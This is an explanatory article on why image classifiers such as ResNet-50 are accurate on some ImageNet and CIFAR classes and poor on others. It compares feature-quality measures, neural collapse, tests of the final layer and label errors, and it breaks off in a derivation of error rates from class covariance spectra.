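# How image classifiers represent the classes they recognise well and the classes they recognise badly

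## Features, class accuracy and the three kinds of prediction

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "laptop" or "ostrich". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are stacks of simple numerical operations called layers. A training procedure adjusts the layers' settings using a large set of labelled pictures. Developers usually report a single accuracy figure, the share of new pictures that the network labels correctly. This figure is an average over classes, so it can hide large differences between them. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Classes Are Not Equal*, trained a standard network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes of roughly equal size, and found one class with 100% accuracy and another with 16%.

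The weak class had about as many training pictures as the strong one, so a shortage of pictures is not an obvious explanation for its lower accuracy. Researchers have therefore compared, for strong and weak classes, the numbers the network computes on the way from picture to label. Some of their terms cover several measurements, so two studies of "feature quality" may have measured quite different things.

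### From pixels to a label

ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, is the usual example in this literature. It takes in a picture as a grid of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, about 150,000 numbers in total. Successive groups of layers turn this grid into coarser grids with more values at each position: 28 × 28 positions with 512 values, then 14 × 14 with 1,024, then 7 × 7 with 2,048. The network then averages each of the 2,048 values over the 49 remaining positions, and the resulting list of 2,048 numbers is the picture's *feature vector*. Every layer produces a list of this kind, but the term on its own refers to the output of the layer just before the final one. The part of the network that produces the feature vector is the *encoder*.

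The *final layer* is linear. It holds a list of weights $w_k$ and a single number $b_k$ for each class $k$, and from the feature vector $h$ it computes one score per class, the *logit*:

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

The label is the class with the largest logit. (Some authors leave out $b_k$, which changes little.) The *softmax* function converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

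$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

These numbers serve as class probabilities, and the largest is the network's *confidence* in its label. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so it never changes the label.

The final layer receives only the feature vector $h$. If a photograph of a laptop and a photograph of a desktop screen produce the same $h$, they get the same label, whatever the final layer's weights. A class can therefore be recognised badly either because the encoder gives its pictures features that overlap with those of other classes, or because the features separate the classes well but the final layer puts the boundaries in the wrong places.

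### Class accuracy and the confusion matrix

*Class accuracy* is the share of one class's test images that the network labels correctly. The *confusion matrix* shows where the rest went. It has a row for each true class and a column for each label, and each cell counts images. Here is an invented one, with 100 test images per class:

| True class | Labelled cat | Labelled dog | Labelled fox |
|---|---|---|---|
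| Cat | 70 | 25 | 5 |
| Dog | 20 | 78 | 2 |
| Fox | 3 | 2 | 95 |

The class accuracies, on the diagonal, are 70%, 78% and 95%. Their mean, 81%, is the overall accuracy because the classes are the same size. A network that labelled every picture "cat" would have a class accuracy of 100% for cats, and only the cat column would show that it had also given that label to dogs and foxes.

Three datasets recur in the studies of strong and weak classes.

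| Dataset | Classes | Training images per class | Test images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | about 1,200 on average | 50 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 100 | 600 in total, for training and testing together | depends on the study |

Mini-ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet for research on learning from a few examples. Researchers in that field put each class entirely in the training set or the test set, so an ordinary classifier needs a new split that divides each class's 600 images between the two.

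ImageNet has only fifty test images per class, so one image changes a class's accuracy by two percentage points. For a class whose true accuracy is 50%, the standard error is about seven points (about five on CIFAR-100). The lowest accuracy among a thousand classes is also partly due to chance. These effects are far too small to explain a gap of 84 points, but they are a reason to distrust a ranking of individual classes that differ by a few points. Cui and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by grouping classes. They sort the classes by accuracy under a reference model (ResNet-50 for ImageNet, WideResNet-34-10 for CIFAR-100) and divide the list into three equal parts, called easy, medium and hard. The classes stay in the same groups when they study another network, so "hard" always means hard for the reference model.

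### What "good features" can mean

At least five measurements go by the name of representation quality.

A *linear probe* tests whether flat boundaries can separate the classes. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the procedure, which freezes the network, fits a new layer of the form softmax$(Wh + b)$ to the features of labelled images, and counts the new layer's errors on other images. Probing the features just before the final layer amounts to retraining that layer, so the probe is most informative at earlier layers. In a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, Alain and Bengio found that the probe error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 after the last block of layers. Some of this improvement probably arose because they averaged each channel over the whole picture before fitting, which left the early probes with far fewer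 numbers to work with. But the error also fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across six blocks that all had 1,024 channels, so this can't explain all of the improvement.

A probe can be highly accurate even when the classes do not form clusters. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) points out that a probe uses the labels, so it can divide a cloud of points that has no visible gaps.

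The *k-nearest-neighbour test* fits no parameters. For each test image, it finds the $k$ training images with the closest feature vectors and assigns the most common label among them. Cui and colleagues use $k = 20$, and *Mono-Forward* (2025), a study of an alternative training method, uses 10. Because the test depends only on nearby images, a class can score well even if its feature vectors form several separate clusters.

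*Feature spread* is how far the feature vectors of one class lie from their mean $\mu_c$. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Class-wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, define it by the mean squared distance over the class's $n_c$ images:

$$s_c^2 = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i=1}^{n_c} \lVert h_i - \mu_c \rVert^2$$

This is a single number for all directions together; the class spectrum breaks the same total down by direction.

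The *distance between class means*, $\lVert \mu_a - \mu_b \rVert$, is defined for a pair of classes. It is not very informative by itself, because doubling every feature doubles every distance without changing the relative distances between classes. Researchers therefore often use ratios, such as the Fisher ratio, which divides the scatter between classes by the scatter within them.

*Robustness* is the average of $\lVert r \rVert / \lVert x \rVert$ over images $x$, where $r$ is the smallest change found to the pixels that alters the predicted label. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured it on 100 test images per network with a search method called DeepFool. Unlike the other four measures, robustness depends on how strongly the encoder reacts to small changes in the pixels, so two images whose feature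 vectors are equally far from a boundary can need very different amounts of pixel change to alter their labels.

These measures need not agree, and eight points in a plane are enough to show it. Suppose that feature vectors have only two numbers, and that two classes have four images each:

- Class A: (1, 3), (1, 1), (1, −1), (1, −3)
- Class B: (−3, 1), (−3, 0), (−3, −1), (1, 0)

Class A's points form a tall column on the right. Class B's points form a tight group on the left, except for one in the middle of A's column. A's mean is (1, 0), and the squared distances from it are 9, 1, 1 and 9, so $s_A^2 = 5$. B's mean is (−2, 0), and the squared distances are 2, 1, 2 and 9, so $s_B^2 = 3.5$. B has the smaller spread, so it is the better class by this measure.

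A linear probe gives the opposite order. A vertical line anywhere between the two groups gets all of A right and loses B's stray. No straight line can do better, since any line that puts the stray on B's side takes at least two of A's points with it. For the neighbour test, take each point's neighbours from the other seven:

| Measure | Class A | Class B | Better class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread, $s_c^2$ | 5 | 3.5 | B |
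| Linear probe | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | A |
| Three nearest neighbours | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | A |
| One nearest neighbour | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | B |

With a single neighbour, the stray causes the two A points next to it to be misclassified, and the order of the two classes flips again. The distance between the means is 3 for both classes, so it can't rank them.

Spread is misleading here because A's points vary only vertically, parallel to the boundary, so the variation never brings them closer to it. Measured only along the horizontal coordinate, A's spread is zero and B's squared spread is 3. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same point about real networks: when the features have many more dimensions than there are classes, ordinary within-class variance penalises a model for variation that does not affect the final layer's output. Its remedy is to measure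 variance only within the directions that the final layer uses.

The evidence of such disagreements in practice concerns rankings of whole models, not of classes. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, compared 260 vision models on six datasets and cite earlier work in which linear probes, nearest neighbours and full retraining ranked models differently. One statistic they tested, the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero singular value of the feature matrix, correlated with accuracy under a linear probe but not under a nearest-neighbour test. They conclude that the correlation mostly reflected the numerical method used to fit the probe.

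### Neural collapse, and why training features can mislead

Which images one measures matters at least as much as which formula one applies. The best-known regularity in this area concerns training images only.

Papyan and colleagues trained networks of three types on seven datasets, and kept training long after the networks had labelled practically every training image correctly. In this late phase they observed four changes, which they named *neural collapse*:

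- The features of each class shrink towards their class mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and equally far apart in angle. With $C$ classes the cosine between any two is $-1/(C-1)$, which is 120 degrees for three classes and barely more than a right angle for a hundred.
- The weights $w_k$ of the final layer line up with the class means.
- The final layer comes to choose whichever class has the nearest mean.

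In a completely collapsed network there would be nothing left to tell a strong class from a weak one. Every class would have zero spread, and every pair of means the same separation. Yet the networks in that experiment were far from perfect on new images. Their ResNet passed 99.6% training accuracy on ImageNet and ended at 64.45% on test images. (It had stood at 65.41% when the late phase began; on most of the other datasets test accuracy rose slightly over the same period.)

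Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured how tightly features cluster around their class means in training and test images. They divided the mean squared distance of features from their class mean by the mean squared distance of the class means from the overall mean. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, this ratio went towards zero on training images but not on test images. They repeated the comparison on five datasets with several architectures, and the test ratio never became negligible.

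A plausible explanation is that a large network has enough capacity to pull each training image towards its class mean individually, even the unusual ones, but does not do this for equally unusual images outside the training set. Hui and colleagues note that a network could even collapse perfectly on its training images and label new images at random. Their experiment on the amount of data is consistent with this explanation. When they enlarged the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the test features became tighter and the training features looser. They acknowledge that the loosening may be an artefact of stopping at a finite time, since they would expect the spread of the training features to reach zero at every dataset size if training continued forever.

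So a weak class may look as compact as a strong one in its training features, and someone who measured only those would miss the weakness. More training images help to close the gap between a class's variance in training and in the wider population. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) proves that this gap is at most of order $1/\sqrt{n_c}$, where $n_c$ is the number of training images in the class. Four times as many images per class therefore halve the bound, though not necessarily the gap itself. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) shows, for a particular training procedure, that near-collapse and low test error occur together when the classes are well separated to begin with.

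Collapse can also be undesirable. Suppose a network learns only to tell animals from objects on CIFAR-10, and its features collapse completely, even on new images. It then produces only two distinct feature vectors, so no classifier built on them could exceed 20% accuracy on the original ten classes. Hui and colleagues ran a milder version of this experiment and found that the more collapsed stages of a network did worse after retraining on finer classes.

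On ImageNet the collapse is incomplete even in training. Zhu and colleagues divide each class's spread by the length of its mean feature vector and report an average of about 0.33 on ImageNet, against 0.00075 on MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits. They attribute the higher value to the difficulty of the task and to two modern training habits, stopping early and randomly altering the training images, which Papyan and colleagues did not do. The ratio compares spread with the mean's distance from the origin, not from other classes, so classes with a value of 0.33 could be well separated or heavily overlapping. It does show that on ImageNet the training features still hold measurable differences between classes. For a small dataset and a long training run, test features are the only safe choice.

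### Correct, incorrect and uncertain

Analyses of individual predictions often label them correct, incorrect or uncertain, but an uncertain prediction can also be correct or incorrect. Correctness depends on the true label, while uncertainty depends only on the softmax output. A prediction is uncertain if it has low confidence or high *entropy*. Entropy is $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes have equal probability.

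All four combinations occur. Suppose that the true class is "cat" in every row:

| Case | Logits (cat, dog, fox) | Probabilities | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 5, 1, 0 | 0.976, 0.018, 0.007 | cat |
| Uncertain and right | 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.412, 0.338, 0.250 | cat |
| Confident and wrong | 1, 5, 0 | 0.018, 0.976, 0.007 | dog |
| Uncertain and wrong | 0.8, 1.0, 0.5 | 0.338, 0.412, 0.250 | dog |

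The two confident rows have the same entropy, 0.13, and the two uncertain rows have 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three classes. The first and third rows therefore can't be told apart from the softmax output alone. Zhu and colleagues separate them by taking the probability of the true class minus the highest probability among the other classes. This difference is 0.96, 0.07, −0.96 and −0.07 down the table, and it is positive when the prediction is correct and negative when it is wrong. Computing it requires the true label.

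Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number changes the confidence but not the predicted label, so it does not affect correctness. For example, multiplying the logits in the second row by ten, to 10, 8 and 5, raises the confidence from 0.41 to 0.88. If we ignore the $b_k$, lengthening the feature vector without changing its direction has the same effect. High confidence may therefore reflect the length of the feature vector as much as its position relative to other classes. Softmax also does not guarantee calibration, which means that predictions made with 88% confidence are right 88% of the time.

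The confidence threshold that separates confident from uncertain predictions is a choice, such as 0.5 or 0.9. Whatever the threshold, the three groups overlap, because every uncertain prediction is also either correct or incorrect. For example, a network might label 80 of 100 images correctly and 20 incorrectly, with 25 of those predictions uncertain, 15 of them correct and 10 incorrect. The three groups would then add up to 125, and a comparison of "uncertain" with "incorrect" features would include the same 10 images on both sides.

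## Whether unequal accuracy on ImageNet comes from the features or the final layer

Cui and colleagues ran several tests on ImageNet to determine whether the low accuracy of weak classes comes from the features or the final layer, and concluded that it comes from the features. The tests are fairly good evidence that the final layer is not the main cause, but the encoder is not the only other possible cause. Two classes may contain pictures that look the same, or the labels may be wrong or incomplete. For the class with the lowest accuracy, labelling seems to explain about a third of the gap.

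### The size of the gap

The class that their ResNet-50 recognised perfectly is "ostrich". The one at 16% is "screen", where it got 8 of the 50 test photographs right. (ImageNet's usual test images are officially its validation set, which is the name most of the literature uses.) The groups show a smaller but still very large difference. All figures are percentages:

| Network and dataset | Easy | Medium | Hard | Best class | Worst class |
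|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 93.1 | 81.1 | 59.4 | 100 | 16 |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 94.1 | 82.6 | 61.5 | 100 | 16 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet | 95.4 | 86.6 | 68.9 | 100 | 20 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 89.8 | 81.4 | 68.5 | 98 | 51 |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-100 | 92.2 | 83.2 | 70.1 | 98 | 57 |
| CLIP ResNet-50, ImageNet | 84.3 | 61.8 | 33.4 | 100 | 0 |
| CLIP ResNet-101, ImageNet | 83.6 | 63.1 | 40.3 | 100 | 0 |

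ViT-B is a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a sequence of small patches. CLIP was trained on captioned pictures from the web. It computes a text vector from each class name and assigns a picture to the class whose text vector is closest to the picture's feature vector.

The CLIP rows are poor evidence about features, even though they look the most dramatic. CLIP uses text vectors in place of the final layer's weights $w_k$, so a badly chosen class name gives a badly placed vector. ImageNet has many bad names. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "ear, spike, capitulum", nominally a class of grain spikes, whose pictures mostly show corn. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) explains that if an adjustment adds a different amount to each class's score, a correct prediction becomes wrong when a rival class gains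 on the true class by more than the margin between them. A CLIP class with 0% accuracy could therefore still have good image features.

Cui and colleagues' examples of easy classes are ostrich, macaw and trilobite, which tend to appear in simple scenes. Their hard examples are velvet, water jug and screwdriver. Velvet is a material, so the class includes pictures of bags and of clothes for people and pets, many of which would also fit another class.

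The gap between the best and worst classes is similar on other datasets. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on FGVCAircraft, a set of aircraft photographs with 100 images per model variant, scored 91.2% on its best class and 9.0% on its worst. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that can also be used as a classifier, ranged from 99% to 11% on CIFAR-100. But Flowers102 is unbalanced, with between 40 and 258 images per class, so its worst class, at 4.7%, may have had too few images.

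Later studies have reproduced the gap on balanced data. *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling* (2025) reports accuracies of 95% for "motorcycle" and 51% for "boy" on CIFAR-100. In the ordinary training run that Zhu and colleagues use as the baseline for their margin method, CIFAR-10 accuracy ranged from 91.4% for automobiles to 62.5% for cats. That range is narrower than ImageNet's, but it is better evidence that a gap exists because CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, which gives a standard error of about 1.5 points for cats.

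### How much of the range is chance

Eight correct out of 50 gives only a rough estimate of accuracy for the "screen" class. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.16 \times 0.84 / 50}$, or about 5 points, so the usual 95% interval, two standard errors either side, would run from 6% to 26%. For the ostrich class, where all 50 answers were correct, the same formula gives an interval of zero width, even though 50 correct answers do not prove that the next will be correct. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows in simulations that such intervals are unreliable on small test sets, while the Wilson interval, a standard alternative, remains reliable. The paper is about language models, but the same statistics apply here. Wilson's formula gives 8% to 29% for "screen" and 93% to 100% for ostriches.

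The lowest of a thousand scores is also likely to understate the true accuracy of its class. Suppose that twenty classes have a true accuracy of 25%. Each has about a 9% chance of scoring 8 or fewer out of 50, so there is about an 85% chance that at least one of them does. The true accuracy of the class that came last is therefore probably somewhat above 16%. The similar minimums for ResNet-101 and ViT-B don't remove this doubt, because all three networks were tested on the same 50 pictures per class.

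The averages for the thirds are much more reliable, since each third contains more than 16,000 images, but sorting distorts them a little. Cui and colleagues group the classes by ResNet-50's scores on these same images, so classes that happen to have harder images are more likely to land in the hard third, and classes that happen to have easier ones in the easy third. A rough calculation, which treats class accuracies as normally distributed, suggests that this adds about 4 points to the 33.7-point gap between the two groups. The CLIP rows may show the same effect. CLIP's ResNet-101 is better than its ResNet-50 overall (62.3% against 59.8%) but slightly worse on the easy third, which was selected using the ResNet-50's own scores. Sorting the classes on half of the images and measuring accuracy on the other half would avoid the problem.

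Chance can explain perhaps ten points of the range between the most and least accurate classes and about four points of the gap between the groups, so most of the difference is real.

### Tests of the final layer

When classes have very unequal numbers of training images, the final layer clearly causes part of the gap in accuracy. Cui and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-LT, a subset of ImageNet in which a few classes have many images and most have few. The common classes had longer weight vectors $w_k$, and the network's predictions were biased towards them. The researchers then froze the encoder and retrained only the final layer, sampling the rare classes more often. The weight vectors became more even in length, and accuracy on the rare classes rose. Because the encoder had not changed, the final layer must have caused at least the part of the gap that retraining closed.

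Cui and colleagues looked for the same fault in networks trained on the full, balanced ImageNet, beginning with the lengths of the weight vectors. These were already about equal from the easiest class to the hardest. That rules out the fault found on ImageNet-LT, but length is a weak indicator of bias in general. *Sampling Control for Imbalanced Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) argues that weight sizes adapt to the scale and spread of the incoming features. It therefore prefers to detect bias from the constants $b_k$, which Cui and colleagues did not measure.

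Next they asked whether hard classes are crowded together in the final layer. For each class $i$ they averaged the cosine between its weight vector and those of all $C$ classes:

$$\mathrm{CMA}(i) = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\frac{w_i \cdot w_j}{\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert w_j\rVert}$$

They call this the class mean angle, but it is a mean cosine, so a smaller value means a wider angle. Most hard classes had smaller values than easy ones, which is the opposite of crowding. They attribute this to training, which pushes apart both the weight vectors and the features of classes that look alike. The weight vectors move easily, but if the features hardly move, the angle is wide and accuracy is poor.

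This is plausible, but an average over a thousand classes can obscure a high similarity to one of them. If "screen" had a cosine of 0.9 with "monitor", that pair would add only 0.0009 to the average. The test shows that hard classes are not close to classes in general, but not how close each is to the class it is most often mistaken for. The largest cosine for each class would have been more informative.

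The last two tests change the final layer instead of measuring it. In one, Cui and colleagues discarded the layer and labelled each image by a vote among its nearest neighbours in the training set. In the other, they trained networks with the final layer's weights fixed from the start in the equiangular arrangement of neural collapse. They did this for both ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, and accuracy still fell steeply from easy to hard classes each time.

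The neighbour vote is more convincing than the test with a fixed final layer, because it uses no learned boundary. With a fixed final layer, the encoder can in principle still produce almost any pattern of logits, since the thousand weight vectors span 999 dimensions and a ResNet-50 feature vector has 2,048. If ordinary training gave the final layer a preference for one class over another, training with a fixed layer could put the same preference into the features.

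Both tests are also limited because Cui and colleagues report the results as curves of class accuracy, without averages for the easy and hard groups. A large gap clearly remains, but we can't tell how much it narrowed. The results are compatible with the final layer causing a quarter of the gap.

The features and the final layer can both contribute to a single bad score. Suppose the photographs in "monitor" and "screen" were indistinguishable, with 50 test images in each class. No classifier could then be expected to average more than 50% over the two classes. One that answered "monitor" for 84% of the pictures and "screen" for 16% would score about 84% on the first class and 16% on the second, while an even split would give about 50% on both. The overlap sets the average, and a slight preference in the final layer determines which class gets the bad score. A neighbour vote on the same features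 might divide the images quite differently, so it would be useful to know what "screen" scored under it.

### The prediction-bias identity

Cui and colleagues also offer a mathematical account of how training produces hard classes. For a class $k$, write $p_k(x)$ for the softmax probability that the network gives to $k$ on image $x$. They add up this probability separately over the class's own images and over everyone else's:

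$$G_p[k] = \sum_{x \text{ in } k} p_k(x), \qquad G_n[k] = \sum_{x \text{ not in } k} p_k(x)$$

$G_n$ is what they call *model prediction bias*. It is the total probability that the class attracts from images that do not belong to it. If $n_k$ is the number of training images in the class, their result is that at the end of training

$$G_n[k] + G_p[k] = n_k$$

The training loss for an image is the negative logarithm of the probability given to its true class. The derivative of this loss with respect to the logit $z_k$ is $p_k(x) - y_k(x)$, where $y_k(x)$ is 1 if the image belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise. Cui and colleagues sum this derivative over all training images and set the total to zero, because training has converged. The $y_k$ terms add up to $n_k$ and the $p_k$ terms to $G_n[k] + G_p[k]$.

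One step needs more justification than they give. At convergence, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the network's *parameters* are zero, but a logit is not a parameter. The step still holds because the constant $b_k$ is a parameter and adds directly to the logit $z_k$ on every image, so the derivative of the total loss with respect to $b_k$ is exactly the sum above. In a final layer without these constants, the identity does not hold in general. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, also disturbs it slightly if it acts on $b_k$. With 1.2 million images and the penalty of 0.0001 that Cui and colleagues used for their ResNets, a $b_k$ of 0.01 shifts the total by about one image, which is negligible.

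Take a thousand classes with 1,000 training images each, and two invented classes among them:

| | Average probability on own images | $G_p$ | $G_n$ | Average probability on the other 999,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy class | 0.93 | 930 | 70 | 0.00007 |
| Hard class | 0.60 | 600 | 400 | 0.0004 |

The hard class receives almost six times as much probability from images of other classes as the easy one does. But with class size fixed at 1,000, $G_n$ is 1,000 minus $G_p$, so the third column follows from the second. Cui and colleagues write that a higher prediction bias towards hard classes "necessarily results in" low accuracy. The identity supports the reverse reading equally well, because a class whose own images give it low probabilities must receive the rest from other images. It therefore cannot establish which came first.

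It does clear up an apparent contradiction. The classes with the most stray probability are the accurate ones on ImageNet-LT but the inaccurate ones on ImageNet. If a common class has 1,000 images and a $G_n$ of 300, its own images get an average probability of 0.70. A rare class with 20 images may have a much smaller $G_n$ of 12, but its own images average only 0.40. A large class can therefore have a large $G_n$ and still give its own images a high average probability. When all the classes are the same size, a larger $G_n$ always means a lower average.

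The identity applies to training images, and Cui and colleagues do not state whether their prediction-bias curves use training or validation images. The totals need not match on validation images. If the probabilities for "screen" added up to 50 over the validation set, which has 50 images of each class, the network would be using the label about as much as it should but giving it to the wrong images. A total of 15 would mean that the network underuses the label, which adjusting the final layer might correct. Comparing these totals with the true counts would test for a biased final layer more directly than the identity does.

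The networks also differ, since the ImageNet curves come from a ViT-B and the tests of the final layer used ResNets. Judging by its accuracies, the ViT-B in the table above learned partly from blends of two images and their labels. For a network trained this way, the identity applies to the blended images, not the originals.

One of their observations goes beyond the identity. They computed the stray probability separately for images from the easy, medium and hard thirds. For easy images, it was spread roughly evenly across the groups, while for hard images it went mostly to other hard classes. Hard classes are therefore mostly confused with one another, as expected if they come in similar-looking pairs and clusters.

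### Feature variance

The positive evidence that unequal accuracy comes from the features is that feature variance rises from the easiest classes to the hardest. Cui and colleagues measured this variance with a trained ResNet-50 and describe the measure as "the $\ell_2$-norm of the class mean feature variance". They most likely computed the variance of each of the 2,048 features within a class, then took the $\ell_2$-norm of those variances.

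That length would be close to the feature spread $s_c^2$ but not identical. The spread is the sum of the features' variances, whereas the length gives extra weight to the features that vary most. With two features, variances of 4 and 0 give a sum of 4 and a length of 4, while variances of 2 and 2 give the same sum but a length of about 2.8. A class could therefore move up this curve because its variation is concentrated in a few features, even if its total spread is no larger.

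Cui and colleagues again do not state which images they used. Features of training images usually cluster more tightly than those of test images, so a curve computed from training images would probably understate the differences at test time. Whichever images they used, the curve shows only a correlation. They attribute the higher variance to the images, arguing that hard classes cover more varied scenes and so overlap more with other classes. *Information Density Imbalance in Visual Object Detection* (2026) lists other properties that researchers have linked to class accuracy, such as the volume and curvature of the region that a class's features occupy, but describes research into the causes as limited.

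### Overlapping pictures and incomplete labels

Features can look worse than they are if the test labels are wrong or incomplete. ImageNet gives each picture one label, even when the picture shows several things, so Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) relabelled the validation set in *Are we done with ImageNet?*. They used six image models to propose labels and kept the original label wherever all the models agreed with it. For the remaining 24,889 pictures, five people judged each proposed label. The resulting set, called ReaL, has 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures. They dropped the other 3,163 pictures, which had no labels left. Under ReaL, a prediction is correct if it matches any of the picture's labels.

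When scored against ReaL's fuller labels, the accuracy of their ResNet-50 rose from 76.1% to 82.9%. Its error rate fell from 23.9% to 17.1%, so around seven in ten of the original errors seem to be genuine mistakes. Cui and colleagues also scored their models against ReaL and found that the worst class improved from 16% to 45%, while the best stayed at 100%. The 45% could be the new score for "screen" or the score of another class that is now the worst. In either case, the fuller labels remove at least 29 of the 84 points between "screen" and the best class. Cui and colleagues give no ReaL figures for the easy, medium and hard thirds, so the effect on the average gap is unknown.

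Hard classes seem to have more than their share of labelling problems, judging by the examples in the relabelling studies. Volkov and colleagues, who relabelled the whole validation set again as ReImageNet, show a picture from "CRT screen", very probably the class that Cui and colleagues call "screen". The object is also a valid "monitor", and the picture contains a keyboard and a website, which are ImageNet classes too. Velvet is among the classes where they often needed several labels for a single object. Beyer and colleagues show a "water jug" that is really a water bottle, and a "hammer" picture that also contains a screwdriver and a power drill. These are only examples, but they include the worst class and all three that Cui and colleagues chose to illustrate hard ones.

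Selection effects are another reason to expect bad labels among the worst scores. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that selecting images because models fail on them raises the share of label errors in the selection. The hard third was selected in the same way, but by class rather than by image. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) cites an earlier study of images with several valid labels, which found that nearly half of the models' apparent errors were acceptable alternatives.

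In their new annotation, Volkov and colleagues find that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, well below the roughly 20% that *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) gives from an earlier relabelling. The 12% amounts to 6,036 pictures, of which 4,150 have an original label that is not among the valid ones and 1,886 show no ImageNet class. The ResNet-50 of Cui and colleagues made about 11,100 errors, so even if it had been counted as wrong on every mislabelled picture, those pictures would account for only a little over half of its errors.

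Beyer and colleagues estimated how accurately a classifier could label each class if it recognised everything in every picture. Their hypothetical classifier, the "unbiased oracle", picks at random from all the valid labels for a picture. On "desktop computer" it would match the original label only 29.9% of the time, because 87% of those pictures also show a monitor and 78% a keyboard. After excluding the fine-grained animal classes, where the human judges were unreliable, they found 253 classes on which the oracle would score below 90%. Accuracy on these classes could therefore be low even if the encoder extracted everything visible in the pictures.

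But real networks easily beat the oracle. Two of the best models of 2020 scored 71.1% on "desktop computer", and even VGG16, a much older network, scored 60.0%. Beyer and colleagues attribute this to how the pictures were originally labelled. The collectors found them by searching for a class name, so a photograph that turned up under "desktop computer" may differ subtly from one that turned up under "monitor", and a network can learn the difference. Ambiguous pictures therefore don't automatically lead to low class accuracy, and some of the accuracy on ambiguous classes comes from learning how ImageNet was put together. That may be why ReImageNet's more complete labels barely help the strongest supervised classifiers. EVA-02, the best of those tested, gained 0.05 points.

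The clearest evidence that the encoder itself matters comes from comparing networks on the same images and labels. ViT-B, which also had pre-training and heavier data augmentation, beat ResNet-50 by 9.5 points on the hard third of classes and by 2.3 on the easy third. ResNet-50 must therefore have missed something in the hard classes that another network could use, although part of the gain may again reflect labelling habits.

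In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) compare a broader set of 326 ImageNet models. Their measure of class balance combines the standard deviation of the class accuracies with that of the classes' average confidences. Models that kept a self-supervised encoder fixed and trained only the final layer were generally less balanced than ordinary supervised ones. Balance improved when the encoder was trained further along with the final layer. This fits the view that the encoder has the most influence on balance, but Hesse and colleagues did not repeat the tests of the final layer. They also found vision-language models to be well balanced, which is hard to reconcile with CLIP's 51-point gap between the easy and hard thirds of classes. The difference may come from their choice of models, or from their score, half of which depends on confidence.

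ReImageNet makes it easier to separate the effects of a weak encoder from those of ambiguous images. It identifies 28,685 validation images that have exactly one valid label, which matches the original label. EfficientNetV2, a supervised network, scores 93.8% on these images, against 88.2% on all images with a valid class. Volkov and colleagues break their results down by type of image, not by class. If accuracy on the hard classes matched accuracy on the easy ones for these images, overlap and labelling would be the main explanation for the usual gap. If it remained much lower, the main explanation would be the encoder. The test would have to compare groups of classes, because each class has only about 29 such images on average.

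## How widely each class's features spread, and how well that predicts accuracy

Cui and colleagues summarised each class's feature variance as a single number, which was higher for harder classes. Kaushik, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Balanced Data, Imbalanced Spectra*, measured the variance separately in each direction for eleven encoders and worked out how it should affect errors. In their data, classes with more widely spread features tend to be less accurate. The correlation between spread and accuracy is around −0.7, so spread accounts for about half of the variation in class accuracy.

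Their starting point is the covariance matrix of a class $c$:

$$\Sigma_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i=1}^{n_c} (h_i - \mu_c)(h_i - \mu_c)^\top$$

The eigenvectors of this matrix are perpendicular directions in feature space, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the class's features along one of them. The eigenvalues, listed from largest to smallest, form the *class spectrum*. Their sum is the squared feature spread $s_c^2$. In the earlier example of eight points in a plane, class A has the spectrum 5, 0 and class B has 3, 0.5.

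### From variance to an error rate

Kaushik and colleagues begin with a model of two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, whose feature vectors follow normal distributions with means $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$ and covariances $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_{-1}$. A classifier with weight vector $\theta$ gives each feature vector $h$ the score $\langle\theta, h\rangle$ and predicts 1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative.

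For an image of class 1, the score is itself normally distributed, with mean $\langle\theta,\theta^*\rangle$ and variance $\theta^\top\Sigma_1\theta$. The classifier makes an error when the score falls below zero. For class −1 the signs are reversed, and the result has the same form:

$$\text{error}(y) = Q\!\left(\frac{\langle\theta,\theta^*\rangle}{\lVert\Sigma_y^{1/2}\theta\rVert}\right)$$

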